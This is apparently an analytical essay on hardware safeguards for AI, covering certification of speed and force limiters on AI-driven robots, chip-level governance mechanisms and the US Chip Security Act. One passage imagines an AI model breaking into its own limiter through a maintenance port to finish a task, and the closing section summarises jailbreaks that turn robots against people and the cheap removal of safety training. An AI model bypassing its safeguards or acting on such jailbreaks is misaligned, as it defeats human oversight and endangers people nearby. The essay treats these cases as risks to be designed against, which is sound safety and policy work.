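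Certifying an emergency stop button does not certify the robot that uses it. The button's certificate would still be valid if a builder connected the button to a program on the AI's computer, where a crash could disable the stop function. Even with correct wiring, the button might stop the arm but leave a wheeled base rolling, or open the gripper and drop the load. Ding and colleagues built the safety system around their humanoid entirely from certified components, but still could not calculate a failure rate for the stop function as a whole.

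Makers also cannot avoid scrutiny by calling a safeguard an optional extra. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery decided that a guard must meet all the legal requirements for guards even if the machine does not need one, because workers may rely on it instead of switching the machine off. The same reasoning should apply to a speed limiter that a robot maker adds voluntarily and advertises.

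### Certifying a speed and force limiter

Suppose a company makes a mobile manipulator (an arm on a wheeled base) and uses a general-purpose AI model to choose its movements. A separate limiter measures the robot's speed and the force at its wrist. If either is too high, two contactors cut the power to the motors and spring-loaded brakes close. The base is wide enough for the robot to stay upright without power. The company also sells the limiter to other robot makers.

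| Step | Is there an accepted method today? |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Yes for a fixed list of tasks, no for open-ended instructions |
| Safety requirement | Yes |
| Independence from the AI computer | Yes for accidental faults, only partly for a model that finds a way around the limit |
| Fault injection | Yes |
| Failure-rate calculation | Yes, if the number of stops is known |
| Security of updates | Partly |
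| Type examination | Yes for the limiter, no for the complete robot |
| Factory surveillance | Yes |

The company starts by listing the ways the robot could hurt someone, such as driving into a person, striking or clamping them with its arm, or dropping a load on them. ISO 12100 provides a method for this, which works well if the robot has a fixed set of tasks. But users can give a robot with a general-purpose model new instructions every day, and there is no accepted way to show that its list of hazards is complete. The limiter deals with fast and forceful contact. If the robot might pick up a knife or a bottle of acid, the analysis has to assign those hazards to another safeguard, such as a locked cabinet.

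Next, the company writes the safety requirement. Suppose the limiter must act when the gripper moves faster than 0.25 metres per second. If the limiter takes 0.1 seconds to cut the power and the motors can accelerate the gripper by 5 metres per second every second, the gripper can reach 0.25 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.75 metres per second. At that speed, it has nine times the kinetic energy it had at the limit. The requirement must therefore state the highest speed the gripper may reach, and the assessor must test with the motors at full acceleration, even if the current model moves gently. Reducing the delay to 0.02 seconds would lower the peak speed to 0.35 metres per second.

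To show independence, the company lists everything the limiter shares with the AI computer, such as power supplies, sensors and network connections. If both use the same speed sensor and its reading freezes, neither detects that the arm is speeding up. The limiter therefore gets its own sensors, processor and power supply, and its brakes close if that supply fails. Functional-safety standards have established methods for this separation, but they assume the AI computer fails by accident. A model that can write and run code might get into the limiter through a maintenance port while trying to finish a task, and there is no accepted measure of how well a port would resist this. The best evidence is a design with no such path. For example, an inspector can open the housing and check that the only data link is physically able to carry signals out of the limiter but not in.

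In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose and check that the robot still reaches a safe state. They cut a sensor wire, freeze a reading, lower the supply voltage or hold one contactor closed. The results support the claimed diagnostic coverage. To show 99% coverage with 95% confidence by random sampling, testers would need to inject about 300 dangerous faults and see the limiter detect every one. For 90% coverage, about 30 would be enough. In practice, engineers analyze how each component can fail and inject faults mainly to check that analysis.

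These tests are much simpler when the limiter is independent of the AI model, because testers don't have to predict what the model will do. They can replace the AI computer with a device that commands maximum speed and force from many different positions. If the limiter passes, the result applies to any model that drives the same motors and arm.

The failure-rate calculation is the same as for any other machine. Suppose the sensors contribute 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and the safety controller 5 × 10⁻⁹. The contactors last two million cycles before 10% of them fail dangerously, and the limiter acts ten times a day. With 90% diagnostic coverage and 10% common-cause failures, the pair of contactors adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Excluding the brakes, the total is about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the range for PL d.

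The limiter's software will sometimes need corrections, so the company has to secure the update path. It can sign each update cryptographically and require someone to turn a key on the robot before the update installs. Under the Machinery Regulation, the machine must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not, and keep a log of each version of its safety software for five years after the upload. The AI model is outside the safety function here, so the log does not have to include it. After an accident, investigators might know which limiter software was running but not which model was controlling the robot, unless the company also kept the model's history.

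Security methods exist for this step, and a product with an EU cybersecurity certificate is presumed to meet the requirements the certificate covers. However, nobody can calculate an hourly rate of successful attacks to add to the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD).

The company then applies for type examination of the limiter. A notified body studies the design documents, examines a sample and carries out tests. If the limiter passes, the body issues a certificate valid for up to five years from the date of issue, but certificates under the new Regulation cannot be used before 20 January 2027. The certificate for Pilz's controller expires in April 2031, so if it was issued for the full five years, it will be usable for only a little over four. The notified body may publish its evaluation report only if the maker agrees, so workers who depend on the limiter may never see the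 test results.

The complete robot cannot get this certificate, even voluntarily, because it is not among the products listed in Annex I. Its maker has to assess it instead. A testing company can still examine the robot under a private contract, but the resulting certificate does not have the legal status of a type examination.

The last step is to ensure that the limiters leaving the factory match the sample. After a type examination, the maker is solely responsible for this, and the Regulation does not require the notified body to visit the factory. A purchasing department could switch to a contactor with half the rated life without any outsider noticing. If the maker instead chooses full quality assurance, the notified body audits it regularly and may visit unannounced to test products. Because a cheaper part can invalidate even a careful calculation, a law that made such limiters compulsory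 should require this kind of surveillance.

### Checklists and safety cases

In checklist certification, a standard sets out requirements and an assessor checks them one by one. Two competent assessors should reach the same result, and the maker knows in advance what will pass. This suits the limiter well but the complete robot much less well, because no list written in advance can cover everything a general-purpose model might do in a hospital corridor. The list of requirements for AI in machinery is also incomplete. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery is planned.

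UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case. The developer claims, for example, that a mobile manipulator is acceptably safe in a particular warehouse. The developer then divides this into smaller claims, such as that the arm cannot strike anyone at more than 0.35 metres per second, and gives evidence for each. An independent assessor looks for gaps in the argument.

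UL 4600 also contains long lists, but they serve as prompts. The developer has to address each relevant topic or justify leaving it out. The standard sets no required failure rate and does not prescribe a hardware limiter, but it does require developers to choose measurements that would show, once the product is in use, that a claim was wrong. For the mobile manipulator, one such measurement could be how many times a day the limiter acts.

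A safety case can cover hazards that no committee thought of, but its quality depends on the people who write and review it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A robot company that needs approval before a product launch has a similar reason to look only for evidence that its product is safe.

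Using both methods makes sense. The limiter would go through checklist certification, and the safety case would explain why the limiter is enough for the robot's intended use and what protects people from hazards the limiter does not cover.

Perlo and colleagues propose compulsory certification for all AI-driven robots before the public may use them. Each robot would have a "model card" describing how its developers trained it, its results on safety benchmarks, its safety measures and where it is designed to operate. Governments could prohibit its use outside those settings and audit the developers. The requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face different tests from an autonomous limousine. A national laboratory, perhaps within an AI safety institute, or private companies could do the testing. More strictly, governments could allow only robots that developers have quantitatively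 proven to be safe.

The proposal is closer to a safety case than a checklist. Perlo and colleagues leave the exact tests to later work with technical experts. They acknowledge that few reliable benchmarks exist, which makes much of the scheme hard to apply today. The card would list a hardware limit only as one of the maker's safety measures. A government could start sooner by first requiring certification of safeguards that do not depend on the model, because laboratories already know how to test them.

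### When the model changes after approval

Suppose an update makes the mobile manipulator work faster, and the limiter now acts 480 times a day instead of ten. The limiter is unchanged, but its contactors wear out 48 times as fast. Their contribution to the failure rate rises from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁸, and the total rises to about 1.15 × 10⁻⁷, still within PL d. However, the contactors now reach two million cycles after 11 years instead of more than 500. If the robot is meant to last 20 years, someone has to replace them during that time.

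A cheaper limiter with a category 2 design could fail to meet its standard after the same update. Such a design normally has to test itself at least a hundred times as often as it acts. If it tested itself every minute, it would run 144 tests for each stop at the old rate but only three at the new one, so it would no longer meet the assumption behind its performance level.

A new model can also make each stop harder on the brakes. If the robot now lifts 20-kilogram boxes instead of 10-kilogram ones, the brakes have to absorb more energy at the same speed. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting how often a humanoid has to make a safety stop as an interim precaution, but this does not protect the brakes from heavier loads.

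The certificate holds only while its conditions are met. If it allows at most 50 stops a day, it does not cover a robot that makes 480. The holder of a type-examination certificate must tell the notified body about any modification to the approved product that may affect its conformity or the certificate's conditions, and such a change needs additional approval. If a neural network is itself the safety function, it could need a new approval each time the developers retrain it. A new driving model needs no approval as long as the limiter stays within its certificate's conditions.

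A factory that changes a machine already in use can take on the manufacturer's duties under the rule on substantial modification. The rule covers only changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that raise the risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, although consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

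The condition about new protective measures leaves a gap. If a warehouse installs another company's model and the limiter wears out faster as a result, the risk may rise without any need for a new protective device. The change is then not substantial, so the Regulation does not require the warehouse to repeat the assessment. The warehouse still has its general duties as an employer, but it may not know that the limiter was designed for ten stops a day.

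The simplest solution is to certify the limiter for the worst case. Its speed and force limits stay fixed whichever model is running, and the reliability calculation assumes the highest number of stops the robot could physically make. This costs more in contactors and brakes, but the certificate stays valid when the model changes. It can also help legally, because a new model is less likely to require new protective devices if the existing ones already keep the robot within the same limits.

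A cheaper solution is for the safety controller to count the stops and, once they exceed the certified number, hold the robot at a low speed until a technician has inspected it. This would enforce the certificate's assumption about the number of stops in hardware. A faulty model could still put the robot out of service repeatedly, but that is a much smaller problem than a worn-out safeguard.

The maker could also agree in advance on a range of permitted changes. Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration can already approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device, and updates that follow the plan need no new application. For a robot, the plan could set the maximum payload, the maximum number of stops and the tests that each new model must pass. This suits frequent updates, but only if the tests can detect the changes that matter.

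### Certificates issued in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have announced certificates for humanoids or AI-based safety devices. Their scopes are narrower than the announcements may suggest.

The closest thing to a certified AI safety function is a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta, which detects people near industrial machines and stops the machine. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the sensor meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and is the first of its kind with such a certificate. Protective stops on most industrial robots need SIL 2 or PL d, so the sensor could add protection to such a robot but could not replace its certified light curtain. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute, are more cautious, writing in a white paper on AI person detection that technical and legal challenges still prevent the use of AI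 in safety-critical environments.

Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that TÜV Rheinland granted three certifications to Mornine, a humanoid robot made by AiMOGA, the robotics unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery. One covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety under the Machinery Directive. The other two cover the robot's radio equipment and its cybersecurity and data protection. AiMOGA calls Mornine the first humanoid certified in both hardware and software under EU rules. The Directive did not require an outside assessment for humanoids, and there was no published test method for their stability. A buyer would need to see the test report to learn what the robot does if its control program crashes.

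The humanoid robot Digit passed an NRTL field inspection at one online retailer's fulfilment site, according to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*. The inspection is useful evidence about that installation, but a warehouse with a different layout or different tasks would need its own assessment.

In February 2026 Mantis Robotics announced that its MR-1, a fast robot arm designed to work without a fence, was certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, according to D2P Magazine. Rocking Robots reports that the company says the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to PL d, compared with 17 in commonly used robots. Mantis presents the arm as a basis for AI-powered robots and humanoids. The certification covers the arm's safety functions and would not extend to an AI model that controlled the arm.

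Some certificates cover a company's working methods, not its products. TÜV SÜD (2026) certified that Pilz has a management system for developing safety components up to SIL 3. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI safety. It covers the management processes of a research centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. Good processes make design errors less likely, but Dongfeng would still need separate evidence that the neural network in a car developed there does not fail to recognise pedestrians.

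## Safety and security limits built into AI chips, and the attempt to require them

Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments can regulate AI partly through its hardware. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a big data centre is hard to hide because it draws so much power, and that the number of calculations in a training run is a rough but measurable guide to what the model can do. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but these controls give officials no way to check after the sale where a chip is or what it computes.

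Engineers have proposed several devices to close this gap. No law requires any of them yet, although in early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a bill about checking the locations of exported chips.

### How the mechanisms work

Most of the proposals build on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, its software or its state. The maker burns a secret key into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (its built-in control software) that carries the maker's signature. A remote computer can then send the chip a random number, and the chip replies with that number and a description of its firmware, signed with the secret key. The random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one.

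When queried, Nvidia's H100 can already show that it is a genuine chip running approved firmware, but not who is using it or for what. According to Ansari, the protection also covers only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin systems would extend it to a whole rack, which is still much smaller than a training cluster.

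A location check also measures how long the signed reply takes. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds,

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × t ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so if the signal went by cable, the chip is within about 1,000 km. A regulator should use the larger figure, because the signal could have travelled by radio, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

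Suppose a company exports chips to Malaysia, and the landmark is in neighbouring Singapore. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The check is much harder in Hanoi, which is about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. If the chip took a millisecond to compute its signature, that would add 150 km to its maximum possible distance from the landmark, and the check could not rule out China.

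The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one could mean smuggling or just a congested network. The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since another device with the key could answer in the chip's place. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

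Unlike a location check, which only provides information, an expiring licence can stop the chip. In the embedded off-switches described earlier, each security block has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. A licensing authority tops up the allowance by issuing a signed authorisation, and the block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its read-only memory. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

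In a milder version, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, a commercial product, already uses the same idea to unlock processor features for customers who pay. An expiring licence counts as hardware-level enforcement because no AI running on the chip can produce the authority's signature. But whoever holds the signing key could also shut down other countries' data centres. And if the circuit that checks signatures is fixed in silicon and mathematicians break the signature method, only new chips will restore the protection.

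On-chip metering counts the calculations a chip performs. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second does about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so reaching that threshold in 90 days would take about 3,200 chips. No single chip's count would look unusual, so the system has to add up the counts from thousands of chips without counting anything twice, and identify which chips worked on the same model. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power consumption. But Nvidia built them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

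A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), places a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data that pass in or out, encrypts the data and keeps a signed record. If sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys or blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

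FlexHEG could also show that a chip was not used for a secret training run, if the record accounts for all 3.1 × 10²¹ operations the chip could have performed. The rules would be in the guarantee processor's software, so governments could agree on new ones without replacing the chips. However, the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through that processor. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and strong physical protection to take several years.

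A cruder proposal would limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside an authorised group, for example to one gigabyte per second, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster. This needs no licences or inspectors, but it is becoming less effective as developers learn to train models across distant sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

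### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's taxonomy has 20 mechanisms, with seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a functional prototype or working system. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to implementation. The taxonomy gives low ratings to the devices on or around the chip.

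| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software, requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Attestation of what a chip computes | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Near-term if built on existing security functions, requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
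| Limits on links between chips | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Ansari finds that enforcement built into hardware is among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms, along with on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. These are also the mechanisms that an international treaty would need most. Ansari rates two forms of enforcement outside the chip as deployable, because cloud companies can already suspend customers and governments already block exports.

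According to one estimate in the taxonomy, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and a rule that binds today's few manufacturers would matter less.

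The ratings may be too low, because Ansari based them on published literature and took the more pessimistic view where sources disagreed. Chip companies may also have undisclosed prototypes. Still, the low ratings for enforcement are plausible, because companies have little reason to spend years on a device that no customer wants and no law requires.

### Why failure rates do not answer the question

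Failure rates like those used to set a safety function's SIL don't account for deliberate attack, which is the main danger to these devices. Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips, and the limit on each fails by accident at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. After a year, about 88 chips would be running without a limit, fewer than one in a thousand. But if someone publishes a flaw in the chips' shared firmware, any owner can remove the limit from all of their chips.

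Functional safety also assumes that the owner wants the device to work. When a safety controller detects a welded contactor and stops the saw, the factory replaces the contactor. The owner of a chip with a broken meter may prefer to leave the meter broken, so the warning has to reach someone else, and the owner must not be able to block it.

A licence system should not always stop a chip when a location check fails, because false alarms would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If the check wrongly failed once in ten years on each chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 27 false alarms a day, and one missing chip can halt a training run that uses thousands.

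A chip regulator needs to know what an attack costs and how many chips that cost can be spread across. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and $500 to apply to each chip. A smuggler with ten chips would pay $100,500 per chip, probably more than each is worth. With 10,000 chips, the cost falls to $600 per chip. Designers can raise it by giving every chip its own secret key, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others. This doesn't help against a flaw in shared firmware, and a published flaw can suddenly make an attack cheap. A certificate based on the cost of attack therefore needs more frequent review than one based on the wear of a contactor.

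### What FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria certify

FIPS 140-3 is one of two established certification schemes that deal with deliberate attack. It is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must buy modules certified under it. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a joint US–Canadian programme issues the certificate. The standard's four levels differ partly in how the module responds to physical attack.

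| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Opening the module leaves visible traces |
| 3 | The module erases its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | The module detects intrusion from any direction and withstands abnormal voltage and temperature |

The guarantee processor in flexHEG resembles a FIPS 140-3 module at level 3 or 4. A certificate would show that it protects its keys well, but not that it counts operations correctly or that a location check has no loopholes. Those functions are outside the module, or at least outside what FIPS 140-3 covers.

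Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard, can cover almost any security function. The maker writes a security target, a document that sets out what the product protects, against what threats and under what assumptions. A laboratory then checks the product against that document. The assurance levels, from 1 to 7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, not how secure it is.

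A separate part of the evaluation, in which laboratory staff try to defeat the product, is closer to what a chip regulator needs. They score the difficulty of an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access it requires. Bank cards are an encouraging precedent because the cardholder may be the one trying to cheat, and card chips routinely pass against highly capable attackers. But a card chip is tiny and simple compared with an AI accelerator, so the practical approach would be to evaluate only the accelerator's small security circuit and show separately that the rest of the chip cannot work without it.

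A certificate's value depends on the assumptions in the security target. If those assumptions include a guarded building and an honest operator, even a certificate at a high assurance level does not show that the chip can resist a smuggler. A government that wanted to use Common Criteria for AI chips should first publish a protection profile (a standard set of requirements) that names the chip's owner as a possible attacker.

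### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing?

Ansari argues that AI chips should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces, rather than tamper-proof, because a state with its own chip laboratories can probably open any device eventually. The model is the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses in its inspections of nuclear sites. A government can cut a seal, but an inspector will notice, and the government then has to explain what happened.

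The history of secure computing supports this argument. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, even though Intel designed it to keep out the computer's own operating system. Ansari also warns that protection against attackers on a network may not hold against someone with physical access to the device.

Tamper evidence also lets inspectors check a sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre have been opened, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The owner doesn't know in advance which 300 the inspector will choose, so even a small amount of cheating is risky.

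However, traces of tampering matter only if someone looks for them and can impose a penalty. They may deter a treaty partner that admits inspectors, but not a smuggler's customer in a country that refuses inspections. By the time anyone examined the customer's chips, the training run might be over. For smuggled chips, the best available evidence is that a chip stops answering its location checks, which tells the exporter something is wrong but doesn't recover the chip. Tamper evidence therefore suits agreements between governments better than export controls, but lawmakers have unfortunately started with export controls.

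### The Chip Security Act, from May 2025 to December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, on 15 May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. In August 2025 Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the Act was still a separate bill in March 2026.

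The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga again proposed adding the Act to the defence bill, this time for fiscal year 2027. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

The defence bill is attractive to attach other bills to because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills on chip exports. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed. Negotiators released their text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, confirms that the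 Chip Security Act is one of the three.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text runs to more than 4,000 pages and would require businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. The Act was therefore close to becoming law on 9 December, but both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it.

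### How the text changed

By June, the *Chip Security Act* was already far more cautious than the version Huizenga introduced, though negotiators may have changed the details since. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, as introduced, with his June proposal, the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter must be able to show | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
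| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures that verify location | The same kinds of measures, but audits or a trusted company's assurances can be enough |
| Who writes the detailed rules | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, consulting three other departments and the public |
| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
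| Kill switches | No clause, but Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | No instruction to require them, and no such study |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules harm US competitiveness and other conditions apply |

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. The change from location to diversion removes the need for any device. The May 2025 text required a chip to have a way to verify its location, whereas under the June text an auditor could visit a data centre in Malaysia, count the chips and report that none were missing.

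The June text accepts periodic "attestations", meaning written assurances from a company that controls the chips, not statements signed by the chips themselves. A "chip security mechanism" may likewise involve nothing on the chip. The third listed method is a ping-based location check of the kind described above, running in software or firmware. Commerce can accept other methods and may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

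A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) introduced the audits, the assurances and the clause on kill switches. Under the June wording, the Act does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. Nor does it direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

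The clause means that Commerce cannot cite the Act as an instruction to impose kill switches, but it does not prohibit them, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers over exports. To ban them, Congress would have to state that Commerce may not require them. A later Congress that wanted an expiring licence in every exported chip would need new legislation, or at least an amendment that gave Commerce a clear mandate.

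No standards body has a formal role. Commerce would write the requirements as regulations, and the June text names neither FIPS 140-3 nor Common Criteria. A mechanism that is not on the list must demonstrate "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, and Commerce would have to define that phrase. Commerce could refer to a security standard in its regulations, and it should do so for the key that signs location replies. The text does require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, which is a better measure of security than any failure rate.

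If the president signed the defence bill in late December 2026 with the June wording intact, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and finish them by the end of the year. Its first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and the department could take until the end of 2030 to require them, or decide not to.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects to these long deadlines. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest operator could borrow or hide chips before a visit. This objection is sound, but Commerce could address it by requiring short-notice visits. The March committee text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail their checks. The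 June text says only that the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, an exporter that learned 50 chips had stopped responding would not have to report it.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost $12 million up to 2031, enough for ten extra staff at the export-control agency. They would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people would be too few to also count chips in data centres around the world, so the system would depend on companies' own audits and assurances, or on automatic pings.

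### Location is not use

Even the strictest ping check would not limit what an AI does. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 5,000 exported chips, all in the approved building and responding within 10 milliseconds. Its operator could use them to train a model that designs weapons, and every check would still pass. A Chinese company could also rent the chips over the internet without moving any of them. Lawmakers treat remote access as a separate problem, and Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would make Commerce require licences for it.

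The Act also does not apply to chips inside the United States, where much of the most advanced training happens. It is an anti-smuggling measure, and its supporters present it as one. If Commerce accepted audits and assurances as verification, the Act would produce only paperwork. Ping-based checks would instead create a network of landmarks, a register of chips and experience with large-scale attestation, all of which a later law on metering or licences could use.

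### The dispute over the Act

Supporters argue that smuggling undermines existing export controls. John Moolenaar, a Republican cosponsor, says in New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* that China is "actively attempting to bypass export controls". FDD Action calls the measures common sense. The bill as introduced could also benefit exporters, since better tracking could let the government allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. That benefit is uncertain because the bill only asks Commerce to recommend such changes.

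The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster is recalling private discussions and is a sponsor of the bill, but other evidence supports him. Ansari rates software location checks as near-term, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software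 that could use signal delays to estimate where its chips were.

Both sides may be right, because "feasible" can mean two things. Nvidia can probably build a ping check that an honest customer's chips pass every day. It is much less certain that the check would work against a smuggler who controls the building, the network and the chips, and nobody has published a test of it at that scale. The association's objection is weak against audits, which are an established and tested method. But its members may not be allowed to use them, because Commerce decides which methods each company must adopt.

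In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This is a serious argument against an expiring licence, but a much weaker one against a location check, which only reads a signed reply and can use functions the chips already have. A location check does reveal where customers keep their chips, so whoever runs the landmarks must protect that information.

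Reber wrote days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. In July 2026, when Congress moved to add the three export bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China is the main target of the controls, so its opposition is expected and isn't evidence that tracking would fail.

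The reaction of buyers elsewhere matters more. Data-centre operators in the Gulf or South-East Asia may not want a foreign government to know where their hardware is, and local privacy law may forbid sending location data abroad. The June text directs Commerce to allow for such laws. If enough buyers switched to Chinese chips without tracking, Commerce could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. It would first have to find that the rules unduly burdened US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not solved the problem of untracked foreign chips.

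## The argument for a legal requirement, premise by premise

The case for requiring hardware safeguards by law, on robots or on chips, rests on five premises:

1. Software safeguards on an AI can fail in ways their makers cannot rule out.
2. A separate hardware safeguard would still hold.
3. The harm involves something hardware can measure, such as force, speed, position or power.
4. Makers will not fit the safeguard widely enough unless the law obliges them.
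5. A legal requirement would do more good than harm.

If all five premises are true of a product, the law should require the safeguard. The last premise is almost enough to support that conclusion by itself, and the other four are about where the benefits would come from. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only about 33% sure that all five are true. The answer also varies by product, because a premise that is plainly true of a factory robot may be doubtful for an AI chip.

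### Can makers rule out software failures?

Some models have refused harmful requests as text but carried them out with robot arms, which is good evidence that safety training cannot be relied on to prevent physical harm. Safety training is also cheap to remove on purpose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Perlo and colleagues point out that four-legged robots and driving assistants inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, so someone who tricks the model into ignoring its rules could make the machine run into people.

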